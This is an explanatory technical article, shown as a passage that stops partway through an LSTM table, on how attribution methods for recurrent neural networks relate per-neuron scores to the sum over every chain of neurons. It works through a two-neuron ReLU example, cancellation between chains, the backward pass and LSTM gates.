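# Attribution in Recurrent Networks: Summing over Every Chain of Neurons versus Linear Scores per Neuron

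## How an input reaches the output through neurons and timesteps

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as a sentence, a sound recording or a series of measurements, one element at a time. At each timestep, it combines the new element with its hidden state, a set of numbers carried over from the previous step, to produce a new hidden state. In the simplest design, the first word of a sentence can affect the final output only through all the hidden states in between.

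Attribution means working out how much each input contributed to a particular output, for instance which word led a network to prefer a plural verb. In a recurrent network, the route an input takes to the output may also be of interest. The input enters at one timestep and spreads over the neurons there, and each later timestep mixes those neurons again until the output is reached. Some attribution methods give a single score to each input, or to each neuron at each timestep. Others score the routes themselves, which are usually far too numerous to list. Both kinds of score come from the same derivative, so we can say fairly exactly which information about the routes the single scores keep and which they lose.

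Recurrent networks were the usual choice for language until they were displaced by transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to look back at every earlier word. They have partly come back because a recurrent state stays the same size as the text grows, while attention needs more memory. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, describe interleaving attention and recurrent layers as a common strategy in state-of-the-art production models, and *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) lists Nemotron-H, Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-Linear among these hybrids.

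The recurrent part of such models affects the output. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B two contexts, each with its own small dictionary and its own instruction about which language to answer in. They then paired the attention cache from one context with the recurrent state from the other and asked a single question. In at least 99% of cases, the answer combined the first context's dictionary value with the second context's language. So the language instruction reached the output through the recurrent state. Because the experiment swapped whole states, it can't show which neurons carried the instruction or between which timesteps.

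### A network of two neurons

The most basic non-linear recurrent network, which Mishra and colleagues trace to Elman (1990), multiplies the old state by a fixed matrix W, adds the input, and puts the result through a squashing function, tanh. A close relative replaces tanh with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

h_t = ReLU(W h_(t−1) + u x_t)

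Here x_t is the input at timestep t, u holds the weights that connect it to the neurons, and h_t is the hidden state. *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units* (2015) proposed starting the training of such networks with a W that copies the hidden state forward.

Take two neurons, A and B, an empty starting state h_0 = 0, the matrix W = [[1, −0.5], [0.5, 1]] and u = (1, 1). Written out, the network is

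A_t = ReLU(A_(t−1) − 0.5 B_(t−1) + x_t)

B_t = ReLU(0.5 A_(t−1) + B_(t−1) + x_t)

At each timestep, neurons A and B each add the new input to their own old value. A also subtracts half of B's old value, and B also adds half of A's old value. Over three timesteps with inputs 2, 1 and 1, the states (A, B) are (2, 2), (2, 4) and (1, 6). The output y is the sum of the last two neuron values, A_3 + B_3 = 7.

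A diagram of this network has loops because A and B feed themselves and each other. Unrolling removes the loops by drawing a copy of both neurons for each timestep, so that arrows only run forward, from A_1 and B_1 to A_2 and B_2, and then to A_3 and B_3. The copies share the same weights. The unrolled network is an ordinary layered network with one layer per timestep.

Each arrow has a local derivative, which is how much the node at its head changes per unit change in the node at its tail. If the head is an active ReLU (one whose total input is positive), the local derivative is the connection weight, so the arrow from B_1 to A_2 has local derivative −0.5. If the head is an inactive ReLU, the local derivative is zero, and to first order no change passes through that neuron. All six neuron copies in the example are active.

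### The chain formula

A chain is one directed route through the unrolled graph from an input to the output. (Papers say "path" or "walk".) The chain's weight is the product of the local derivatives along it. The formula on which everything else depends connects chains to the derivative of the output:

∂y/∂x = sum, over all chains from x to y, of the product of the local derivatives along the chain

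Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, credit the result to Bauer (1974) and call the chains Bauer paths. The result is the ordinary chain rule, multiplied out. A small change in the input travels along every arrow. Each arrow multiplies the change by a local derivative, and where arrows meet, the changes add.

The second input of the example is small enough to do by hand. From x_2 the influence can enter at A_2 or B_2 and continue to A_3 or B_3, which makes four chains:

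| Chain from x_2 | Chain weight |
|---|---|
| A_2, then A_3 | 1 |
| A_2, then B_3 | 0.5 |
| B_2, then A_3 | −0.5 |
| B_2, then B_3 | 1 |

The weights sum to 2. Rerunning the network with x_2 = 1.1 instead of 1 confirms this, giving 7.2 instead of 7. The input x_1 goes through one more layer of mixing and has twice as many chains. The number of chains doubles with every further timestep, but backpropagation (the standard algorithm for derivatives) finds the sum of their weights without listing them.

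The formula is exact, but it decomposes a derivative at a single input. The local derivatives depend on which ReLUs are active, and that can change with the input, so a chain weight of −0.5 on this sequence may not hold for another, even in the same network.

### Gates and the LSTM

The derivative along a long chain is the product of many local derivatives, and such products tend to shrink toward zero or grow very large. For example, multiplying twenty factors of 0.5 gives about one millionth. A network with this problem has trouble learning that something early in a sequence matters much later.

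The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is the best-known remedy. Besides its hidden state h_t it has a second one, the cell state c_t, and it controls both with gates. A gate is a computed number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a signal and so decides how much of it passes. The LSTM computes its gates afresh at every timestep from the current input and the previous hidden state. The forget gate f_t scales the old cell state, the input gate i_t scales a newly computed candidate c̃_t, and the output gate o_t scales what the cell releases:

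c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · c̃_t

h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)

When the forget gate is near 1, the direct connection from c_(t−1) to c_t has a local derivative near 1, so influence can persist through it for many steps.

Gates also add chains. A product has two incoming arrows, and the local derivative along each is the value of the other factor. An early word can therefore act on the cell directly, or act on a later forget gate and change how much of something else the cell retains. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the chain formula using only connection weights and activation slopes, so they restrict it to layers without multiplicative units. Du and colleagues treat multiplication as another elementary operation, so their version also covers LSTMs.

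### Gradient-times-input

A derivative measures sensitivity, which is different from contribution. An input of zero can have a large derivative and still have added nothing. Gradient-times-input deals with this by multiplying the derivative of the output with respect to an input by that input's value:

score of x_t = x_t · ∂y/∂x_t

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, describe the product as a first-order approximation to the effect of setting the input to zero. For the example it gives:

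| Timestep | Input | State (A, B) | Derivative of y | Gradient-times-input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (2, 2) | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | (2, 4) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | (1, 6) | 2 | 2 |

The first input has the smallest derivative and the largest score. Ancona and colleagues would call the derivative a local attribution because it measures the effect of tiny changes around the actual input. The product would be a global attribution, which measures the input's effect relative to a baseline, here zero.

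Setting x_1 to zero tests its score of 3 directly. The states become (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1.5, 2.5), and the output falls by 3, to 4. The approximation is exact here because no ReLU happens to switch off. If we remove x_2 and x_3 instead, neuron A's total at the last step falls to −0.5. The ReLU turns that into zero, so the output is 3.5, whereas the scores predict 3.

### When the scores add up

The three scores sum to 7, the whole output, so they satisfy completeness. In attribution papers, completeness means that the scores sum to the output minus the output at the baseline. The baseline here is an all-zero input, for which this network outputs zero.

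*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) shows that this sum equals the output in any ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that neurons usually add to their totals), whereas the exact match in the removal test is not guaranteed. Without bias terms, multiplying all inputs by a positive number k multiplies the output by k. For example, doubling the example's inputs to 4, 2 and 2 doubles every state and gives y = 14. Differentiating f(kx) = k f(x) with respect to k and setting k = 1 gives the sum of each input times its derivative on the left and f(x) on the right. A recurrent network must also start from a zero state, because a non-zero h_0 would act as an extra input that receives no score.

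With a bias, the input scores no longer sum to the output. If neuron A receives an extra 1 at every timestep, the states become (3, 2), (4, 4.5) and (3.75, 7.5), and y = 11.25. All ReLUs are still active, so the derivatives are unchanged and the input scores are still 3, 2 and 2. These sum to 7, and the remaining 4.25 comes from the bias. Srinivas and Fleuret account for this difference by treating biases as inputs with their own scores. Here the three copies of the bias receive 1.75, 1.5 and 1, which sum to 4.25.

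Curved activation functions leave a remainder even without biases. A single tanh neuron with input 2 outputs about 0.96, but its slope at that point is only 0.07, so gradient-times-input assigns the input 0.14. Srinivas and Fleuret call this remainder an implicit bias. Shrikumar and colleagues raise the same problem for LSTM gates. A gate that is almost fully open or shut has a slope near zero, even though the input that opened or shut it may matter a great deal.

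Multiplication, by contrast, makes the score too large. If the output is x times x and x is 3, the output is 9 and the derivative is 6, so the score is 18. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find this doubling in the gated layers of transformers after freezing the other non-linearities. They correct it by halving the gradient at each such multiplication, a rule they take from layer-wise relevance propagation. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, show more generally that if scaling the input by k scales the output by k to some power, dividing gradient-times-input by that power restores completeness. An LSTM doesn't follow such a scaling law because its gates saturate. Its scores can be too small or too large, and readers can't tell which from the scores alone.

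### Chains and the integration line

"Path" has a second meaning in this literature. Integrated gradients, a popular attribution method, averages the derivative over a line of artificial inputs from a baseline to the real input. This line is the path in the method's path integral, and it passes through inputs, not neurons. In the example, with a baseline of zero, the line runs from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 1, 1), and its midpoint is (1, 0.5, 0.5). Each point on the line is a complete input, and running the network on it involves all of the network's chains. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) combines the two kinds of path by computing the weight of each chain through an LSTM and averaging that weight along an integration line.

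### What a score of 3 leaves open

A second network has the same inputs, u and output rule, but W = [[0.5, 0], [1, 0.5]]. Its states are (2, 2), (2, 4) and (2, 5), and its output is 7. Its gradient-times-input scores are 3, 2 and 2, the same as in the original network. In this second network, B has no connection to A and no chain has a negative weight, whereas in the original, B feeds A through a weight of −0.5, and the first input's negative contributions along some chains cancel part of its positive contributions along others.

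The 3 means that the output rises by 1.5 per unit of the first input, near the actual values. Because the network uses ReLUs and has no biases, the 3 is also a share of an exact total of 7. Du and colleagues point out that the derivative sums over all chains, so it doesn't show whether a few of them dominate. For the first input, it doesn't show whether the influence stayed mostly within one neuron or crossed between A and B, or how far the positive amounts exceeded 3 before the negative ones partly cancelled them.

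## Why the chains multiply while their total stays cheap

In a fully connected network, every neuron feeds every neuron of the next timestep, so a chain branches at each step. Let H be the number of neurons, and let k be the number of timesteps an input's influence passes through, counting its own (k = 1 for the last input). At each of those timesteps a chain can be in any of H neurons, which makes H^k chains. In the two-neuron example, x_3 has 2 chains, x_2 has 4 and x_1 has 8, so there are 14 altogether. Over T timesteps the total is

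H + H² + … + H^T = H(H^T − 1)/(H − 1)

With 650 neurons and ten timesteps, the first input alone has 650^10 chains, or about 1.35 × 10^28. Evaluating them all at a billion per second would take more than 400 billion years. But the unrolled graph has only about 3.8 million edges, nearly all of them in the nine 650 × 650 blocks between neighbouring timesteps. One more timestep adds about 423,000 edges and multiplies the number of chains from every earlier input by 650.

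Hochreiter, in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, counts n^(q−1) terms for n neurons and q steps. His count is lower because he fixes the neuron at each end, whereas here the input can enter at any neuron and the output depends on all of them. The number of chains grows exponentially with depth, in ordinary layered networks as well as recurrent ones. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, count about 10^28 chains in a network with 784 inputs and 12 layers of 128 neurons.

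### Shared weights and missing connections

The example has four recurrent weights however long the sequence is. Reusing them at every step doesn't reduce the number of chains, because a chain is a route through copies of neurons, and each time step has its own copies. The chain A_1, A_2, B_3 crosses from A to B at the last step, and the chain A_1, B_2, B_3 crosses one step earlier. Both use the same A-to-B connection, and both happen to have weight 0.5. But resetting B_2 would disturb only the second chain, and if the ReLU switched off in just one of A_2 and B_2, the two weights would no longer match.

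*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) likewise unrolls transformers that run the same block of layers several times, giving each run its own node in the graph. It warns that a standard activation recorder silently keeps only the last run's state. Unrolling also keeps the number of chains finite, since a chain in the original looped diagram could go round forever.

Missing connections reduce the number of chains. If each neuron receives input from only d neurons, an input has H·d^(k−1) chains. If we delete 90% of the recurrent connections in the 650-neuron network, leaving each neuron with 65 incoming ones, the number of chains for the first input falls by a factor of a billion, to about 1.35 × 10^19, which is still far too many to list.

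The location of the missing connections also matters. *ParaRNN* (2026) builds a recurrent layer from several small recurrent networks that don't feed one another. If we split 650 neurons into 65 such groups of ten, the first of ten inputs has 6.5 × 10^11 chains. Each chain stays within one group, but the count is still exponential in k because each group is fully connected.

In the second two-neuron network from the previous section, B has no connection to A. A chain that enters B has to stay there, so chains differ only in when they cross from A to B, if they cross at all. An input then has k + 1 chains instead of 2^k. Removing one of the four connections makes the growth linear rather than exponential, because exponential growth requires a neuron that can feed back to itself by more than one route.

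Inactive ReLUs also remove chains, but only for the given input sequence. If half of the 650 neurons are inactive at every timestep, 325^10 chains from the first input, or about 1.3 × 10^25, still have non-zero weight. The gates of a trained LSTM increase the number of chains.

### The eight chains of the first input

For x_1 in the original example, the chains are few enough to write out:

| Chain from x_1 | Local derivatives after entry | Chain weight |
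|---|---|---|
| A_1, A_2, A_3 | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| A_1, A_2, B_3 | 1 × 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A_1, B_2, A_3 | 0.5 × (−0.5) | −0.25 |
| A_1, B_2, B_3 | 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 |
| B_1, A_2, A_3 | −0.5 × 1 | −0.5 |
| B_1, A_2, B_3 | −0.5 × 0.5 | −0.25 |
| B_1, B_2, A_3 | 1 × (−0.5) | −0.5 |
| B_1, B_2, B_3 | 1 × 1 | 1 |

The weights sum to 1.5, the derivative found earlier, and their absolute values sum to 4.5. The positive weights therefore add up to 3 and the negative ones to −1.5, so half of the positive influence cancels. The first input has a value of 2, so its score of 3 is the sum of +6 and −3. In the second network, the same score comes from four chains with weights 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, which are all positive, so nothing cancels.

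The gap between the two sums widens with distance. The figures below extend the example to longer sequences, with later inputs large enough to keep every ReLU active:

| Timesteps crossed (k) | Chains | Sum of weights | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.5 | 6.75 |
| 5 | 32 | −0.875 | 10.125 |
| 10 | 1,024 | −2.8 | 76.9 |

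Each further timestep multiplies by the matrix W once more, so long-run growth depends on W's eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions. For the absolute sum, W is replaced by |W|, which is W with its minus sign removed. The largest eigenvalue of |W| is 1.5, and the absolute sum is exactly 2 × 1.5^(k−1). W itself has the complex eigenvalues 1 ± 0.5i, whose modulus (size) is √1.25, or about 1.118, and the net sum is at most 2 × 1.118^(k−1) in size. The net sum changes sign as k grows because W rotates a vector by about 27 degrees each time it stretches it.

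At k = 4 the derivative is only 0.5, a third of its value at k = 3, although the chains are stronger in total. A small gradient can therefore come from strong chains that nearly cancel, and this balance is easy to upset. Deleting the connection from B to A, for example, raises the derivative at k = 4 from 0.5 to 3.5.

Hochreiter also notes that adding neurons to a network increases the number of terms in his sum but doesn't necessarily increase the error signal that flows back, because the terms may differ in sign.

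### Cancellation in trained networks

Two hand-picked neurons can't tell us whether cancellation matters in practice. There is evidence that it does, though it comes from networks without recurrence.

Liu and colleagues trained a small network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They picked a first-layer neuron that was very active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the output for "3". That neuron connects to each output by 16,384 routes through the two later layers. Liu and colleagues scored all the routes, using chain weights averaged along an integration line, and found that the contribution was small because positive and negative routes cancelled, not because the routes were weak. The positive and negative totals were about as large as those for the outputs "8" and "9", where the neuron had a strong net effect.

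Scores for whole neurons in the next layer did not show much of this cancellation. Those scores mostly had the same sign, so much of the cancellation occurred within individual scores, among routes that shared a neuron. The researchers chose the neuron studied here partly because its activity and contribution were poorly correlated, so the case shows that heavy cancellation occurs in a trained network, but not how often.

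In language models, cancellation has caused attribution patching, a popular shortcut, to miss important components. Activation patching measures a component's effect by replacing its value with its value on a different prompt and rerunning the model. Attribution patching estimates the same effect without the rerun, by multiplying the change in value by the gradient. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that this estimate can fail when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a tenth, making it −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

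Kramár and colleagues recompute the gradient once per layer, blocking a different layer each time, and average the absolute results. Blocking a layer removes some of the routes, so the remaining ones cancel less completely. They also examined three of the worst misses that this corrected. In two, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among components with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect routes can't explain that miss.

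A network may also compute by means of cancellation. Liu and colleagues give the example of the retina, which detects edges because inhibition through parallel pathways cancels excitation wherever the image is uniform. A method that measured only net effects would miss both the excitation and the inhibition in the uniform regions.

### The backward pass

Adding up 10^28 chain weights is feasible because the chains overlap. In the example, every chain that reaches A_2 finishes in one of the same two ways, through A_3 with weight 1 or through B_3 with weight 0.5. The distributive law, ab + ac = a(b + c), lets us add the weights of these endings first, giving 1.5, and then multiply this sum by the weight of each beginning. The backward pass does this at every neuron copy, working from the output towards the inputs.

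Since y = A_3 + B_3, the derivatives of y with respect to the last two neurons are (1, 1). At timestep 2, each neuron collects what lies ahead of it, multiplied by the local derivative on the way there:

∂y/∂A_2 = 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5

∂y/∂B_2 = −0.5 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 0.5

Timestep 1 needs only these two numbers, and not the four chains behind them:

∂y/∂A_1 = 1 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.75

∂y/∂B_1 = −0.5 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = −0.25

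The first four chain weights in the table of eight sum to 1.75, and the last four sum to −0.25. Each input feeds both neurons with weight 1, so adding the two numbers at each timestep gives the derivatives 1.5, 2 and 2 for the three inputs.

This is dynamic programming, a technique that solves each shared subproblem once and stores the answer. The pass uses each edge once, so its running time is proportional to the number of edges. This saves nothing in the three-step example, which has 16 edges and only 14 chains. With twenty timesteps, the same network has 118 edges and 2,097,150 chains.

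Reps (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation and Backpropagation*, describes differentiation as a path problem that we can solve from either end. If we start from x_1 and work forwards, the derivatives of the neurons with respect to x_1 are (1, 1), then (0.5, 1.5), then (−0.25, 1.75), and the last pair again sums to 1.5. A forward pass covers only one input, so x_2 would need a second pass. *Backpropagation in the Simply Typed Lambda-calculus with Linear Negation* (2019) explains that a single backward evaluation gives the derivatives for all inputs, however many there are.

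*Matching neural paths* (2017) proves that sums over paths can be computed in linear time for any pair of operations in which one distributes over the other. Addition and multiplication are one such pair, and a maximum can also replace the sum.

### What the pass keeps and what it loses

The backward pass computes the exact total over all chains to the output from each input and each neuron copy. Combined with a forward pass, it also gives the exact sum over the chains through any single neuron or edge. For x_1, the chains through A_2 sum to 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, where 0.5 is the forward derivative at A_2 and 1.5 is the backward one. The chains through B_2 also sum to 0.75. For the edge from A_2 to B_3, we multiply the forward derivative 0.5, the edge's own derivative 0.5 and the backward derivative 1 to get 0.25.

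However, the separate chains can't be recovered from these results. Both neurons at timestep 2 have a positive value of 0.75, even though half of the eight chains are negative. The stored vectors don't preserve the separate chains either. The second two-neuron network has the same backward vector at timestep 2 as the original, (1.5, 0.5), but its 0.5 at B_2 comes from one chain of weight 0.5, while the original's is the sum of a chain of weight 1 and another of −0.5. No calculation from the vector alone could distinguish these cases.

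Keeping more detail takes more computation, and the amount depends on which detail is kept. *RNNbow* (2019), a tool for visualising how recurrent networks learn, separates a training gradient by the timestep where an error occurs and the earlier timestep that it reaches. The usual single pass merges these terms, so RNNbow uses a slower calculation that takes time proportional to n² rather than n for n timesteps. This is practical because there are only about n² pairs of timesteps. Separating the gradient by neuron at every step would again produce H^k terms.

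Researchers can also make the backward pass leave some chains out. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) measures how one part of a language model directly affects another. An ordinary derivative would also include the indirect routes between them, so the method restricts where gradients can flow, and the result is a sum over fewer chains.

The total amount of cancellation is also quick to compute. Du and colleagues show that the sum of absolute chain weights takes linear time, because the absolute value of a product is the product of the absolute values. Running the backward pass on the example with 0.5 in place of −0.5 gives (1, 1), (1.5, 1.5) and (2.25, 2.25), and the last pair adds up to 4.5. Combining this with the signed total of 1.5 gives a positive total of 3 and a negative total of −1.5. Two backward passes are therefore enough to find how much cancels, but not which chains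 cancel each other.

The absolute sum also depends on which parts of the network are treated as nodes. Lu and colleagues note that an LSTM's nodes can be its gates or the individual neurons inside those gates, and that this choice changes the paths and the size of their contributions without changing the model. If each timestep's whole state were a single node, x_1 would have just one chain and nothing could cancel between chains, but the derivative would still be 1.5. A figure for cancellation is therefore meaningful only when the choice of nodes is given.

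### Vanishing and exploding gradients

A gradient vanishes if it shrinks exponentially with the number of timesteps it crosses, and explodes if it grows exponentially. For a linear recurrence, *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) states that a largest eigenvalue modulus of W below 1 is sufficient for the gradient to vanish, and one above 1 is necessary for it to explode. The example is linear while every ReLU stays active, and its largest eigenvalue modulus is 1.118. The reuse of weights does matter here. *On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies* (2017) points out that any gain other than 1 compounds exponentially because W is the same at every step.

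These conditions concern the net sum of the chains, which can vanish while the absolute sum explodes. Multiplying all four recurrent weights in the example by 0.8 lowers the modulus for W to 0.894, but the largest eigenvalue of |W| is still above 1, at 1.2. For an input that crosses 20 timesteps, the derivative has a magnitude of at most 0.24, while the absolute chain weights sum to about 64. The strongest chain has a weight of only about 0.014, but there are about a million chains, and their number grows faster than their weights shrink.

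Hochreiter's analysis contains the same distinction. He considers neurons with a logistic activation function, whose slope never exceeds 0.25. If every connection weight is smaller than 4 in absolute value, every factor in a chain is below 1 and each chain's weight decays exponentially. His bound guarantees that the sum over all chains also decays only if the connection weights are smaller than 4/n, where n is the number of neurons. For 650 neurons, that limit is about 0.006. Hochreiter adds that the sum can reach its upper bound only if all the chains have the same sign. If the signs are mixed, cancellation alone can keep the gradient well below the bound.

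The LSTM was originally designed to protect one kind of chain. The first version, described in *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1996), had no forget gate, and each memory cell fed itself through a connection with weight exactly 1. An error signal could travel back along this connection indefinitely without shrinking or growing. The training method deliberately left most chains out of the gradient by cutting off signals that would otherwise flow further back in time through a cell's gates and other inputs. On a task that required remembering a symbol for 100 steps, the LSTM succeeded in every trial, while ordinary backpropagation through time never did.

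Later LSTMs usually learn from the full gradient, which includes the other chains again. In *h-detach*, Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues (2018) write the LSTM's gradient as a product of matrices A_t + B_t, one for each timestep, where A_t holds the cell-state route and B_t holds everything that passes through the hidden state. Expanding the product gives one term for every way of choosing A or B at each timestep. The term that uses A throughout stays bounded for a given number of timesteps. The terms with many B's contain high powers of the network's weights, so these terms far outweigh the cell-state term if the weights are large.

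The number of routes of a given kind poorly predicts their share of the total. A residual network, in which each block adds its output to a signal that also skips the block, can be expanded into routes in a similar way. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, groups these routes by how many blocks they pass through. With 48 blocks there are 2^48 routes, and most pass through roughly half the blocks, but in Everett's measurements at the start of training, routes through only a few blocks dominated the gradient. In the LSTM with large weights, the routes that leave the direct connection dominate instead.

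Kanuparthi and colleagues tested whether the swamped term, A_t, mattered by randomly blocking gradients through the hidden state during training, which on average shrinks B_t and leaves A_t unchanged. On a task where the LSTM had to reproduce symbols it had seen 300 steps earlier, the best run reached about 82% accuracy with ordinary training and 100% with blocking. They also trained LSTMs to classify handwritten digits from one pixel at a time. Both versions ended at 98.5% accuracy, but the LSTM trained with blocking learned faster.

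## Splitting gradient-times-input over neurons

A forward and a backward pass together give the exact sum over the chains through any one neuron copy. We can use these sums to split an input's score into one part per neuron without listing the chains. The parts add up to the score when we sum them over one slice, meaning the whole state that one timestep passes to the next.

In the example, slice 2 is the pair (A_2, B_2). The first input can reach the output only by changing this pair, so the chain rule has two terms:

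∂y/∂x_1 = ∂y/∂A_2 · ∂A_2/∂x_1 + ∂y/∂B_2 · ∂B_2/∂x_1

Multiplying both sides by x_1 leaves gradient-times-input on the left and one score per neuron on the right. For any unit j in a slice, the score is

score of unit j for input x = ∂y/∂h_j · ∂h_j/∂x · x

As in the previous section, the product of the two derivatives is the total weight of the chains through j. Each chain passes through exactly one unit in the slice, so adding the scores of all units in the slice counts every chain once and gives the input's total score.

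*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) derives this split for hidden layers in general. The split forms a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Each row sums to that input's gradient-times-input, and each column sums to that neuron's score for all inputs together. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) had already split integrated gradients in the same way and called the result conductance.

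For the first input of the example, whose value is 2, the split is:

| Slice | Derivatives of (A, B) with respect to x_1 | Derivatives of y with respect to (A, B) | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1.75, −0.25) | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | (−0.25, 1.75) | (1, 1) | −0.5 | 3.5 |

Slice 1 shows that, on balance, the part of x_1 that enters at B_1 lowers the output, which can't be seen from the total of 3. The second network from the first section, which has no negative chains, also gives x_1 a score of 3, but that score splits as (2.5, 0.5), (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 2.5). So only slices 1 and 3 distinguish the two networks.

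### One slice at a time

Each slice accounts for the full 3, so adding the three slices gives 9, because every chain from x_1 crosses all three and is counted three times. Chains from x_2 cross two slices and chains from x_3 cross one, so the total over all inputs and slices would be 9 + 4 + 2 = 15, even though the output is only 7.

Dividing x_1's sum by three brings the total back to 3 and gives A and B 1.5 each. But each chain then counts towards a neuron in proportion to how often it visits that neuron, so a chain that stays in A throughout counts fully towards A, and a chain that visits A once counts by a third.

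Liu and colleagues prove the general rule that scores for sets of chains add up to the total if every chain belongs to exactly one set. The units of one slice divide the chains this way, but A_1 and B_2 don't, because some chains pass through both and others through neither.

### Activation-times-gradient

A common score for a hidden neuron is its activation h_j times ∂y/∂h_j, which is not specific to any one input. In slice 2, A_2 scores 2 × 1.5 = 3 and B_2 scores 4 × 0.5 = 2. These scores sum to 5, but x_1 contributes only 3. The sum is larger because the state at timestep 2 also contains the effect of x_2.

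The relation to the split is exact here. The part of the network that computes A_2 is itself a ReLU network without biases, so A_2 equals the sum of each input times its derivative: 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2. For B_2 the same sum is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4. Multiplying these sums by the backward derivatives gives:

| | A_2 | B_2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of x_1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Share of x_2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
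| Activation-times-gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Combining the inputs can change the sign of a neuron's score. In slice 3, activation-times-gradient is (1, 6), so A_3 seems to raise the output, but its share for the first input is −0.5.

With curved activation functions, the two scores no longer match. If the output copies the activation of the tanh neuron from the first section, with input 2, activation 0.96 and slope 0.07, activation-times-gradient gives the neuron 0.96, while the split gives it 0.14. According to Melander and colleagues, the scores differ because activation-times-gradient assumes linearity between the baseline and the real input only for the part of the network after the neuron, while the split assumes it for the whole network. Activation-times-gradient therefore handles a gate or neuron that saturated early on better, but it doesn't show which input was responsible.

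Activation-times-gradient also predicts fairly well what happens if we remove a neuron. Dhamdhere and colleagues took 100 photographs and, for each, removed ten filters from an image classifier, one at a time. (A filter is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different places.) The drop in the classifier's score had a correlation of 0.92 with activation-times-gradient, 0.79 with conductance and 0.07 with the activation alone. They caution that removing one filter at a time is close to measuring a gradient in a single large step, so the test favours activation-times-gradient.

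The prediction can fail even in the two-neuron network. Resetting B_2 to zero lowers the output by 2, as its score predicts. Resetting A_2 to zero lowers neuron A's total at the last step to −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the output falls by only 2 instead of the 3 that A_2's score predicts.

### Where the biases go

Suppose neuron A again receives an extra 1 at every timestep. All the ReLUs stay active, so the derivatives and the split of every input stay the same. The activations change, and in slice 2 they are now (4, 4.5), which makes activation-times-gradient (6, 2.25), or 8.25 in total. The inputs account for (3, 2) of this. The remaining (3, 0.25) comes from the two copies of the bias added so far, with (1.5, 0.25) from the first and (1.5, 0) from the second.

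In the last slice, activation-times-gradient adds up to the full output of 11.25. The split also adds up to 11.25 if we treat the biases as inputs, as Srinivas and Fleuret do, and give each copy its own row in the table. A bias added directly to the output would need a separate entry, since it doesn't pass through any slice.

Biases can also make activation-times-gradient too large. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a neuron that feeds a ReLU with a bias of −1. If the neuron's activation is 1.1, the output is 0.1, but the neuron's score is 1.1, because the score leaves out the −1. (Their own example puts the activation just below 1, where the gradient is in fact zero. The overshoot appears just above 1.)

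Bias-free ReLU networks are also the networks on which gradient-times-input coincides with one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026).

### The slice of an LSTM

An LSTM passes two vectors from each time step to the next, the cell state c_t and the hidden state h_t, so a layer with H memory cells has 2H units in each slice. Leaving out either vector loses chains, because influence can go from c_t directly to c_(t+1) without passing through h_t, and from the input through the output gate to h_t without passing through c_t.

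Including both sets can count a chain twice, because the LSTM computes h_t from c_t. A chain that runs from c_t through h_t to the next timestep passes through two units of the slice, and scoring both in the ordinary way counts it once for each. To avoid this, we treat the rest of the network as a function of two separate variables, c_t and h_t, and take the derivative with respect to each while holding the other fixed. The derivative for c_t then covers only the chains that go directly to c_(t+1), while the derivative for h_t covers all chains that leave through h_t, including those that came from c_t.

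In an example with one memory cell and made-up derivatives, each unit of input changes c_t by 1 and h_t by 0.8, of which 0.5 comes through c_t and 0.3 through the output gate. The output changes by 0.9 per unit of c_t if h_t stays fixed, and by 0.4 per unit of h_t if c_t stays fixed. If h_t changes with c_t, the output changes by 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.1 per unit of c_t.

| Units scored | Calculation | Result |
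|---|---|---|
| Both, each with the other fixed | 0.9 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 | 1.22 |
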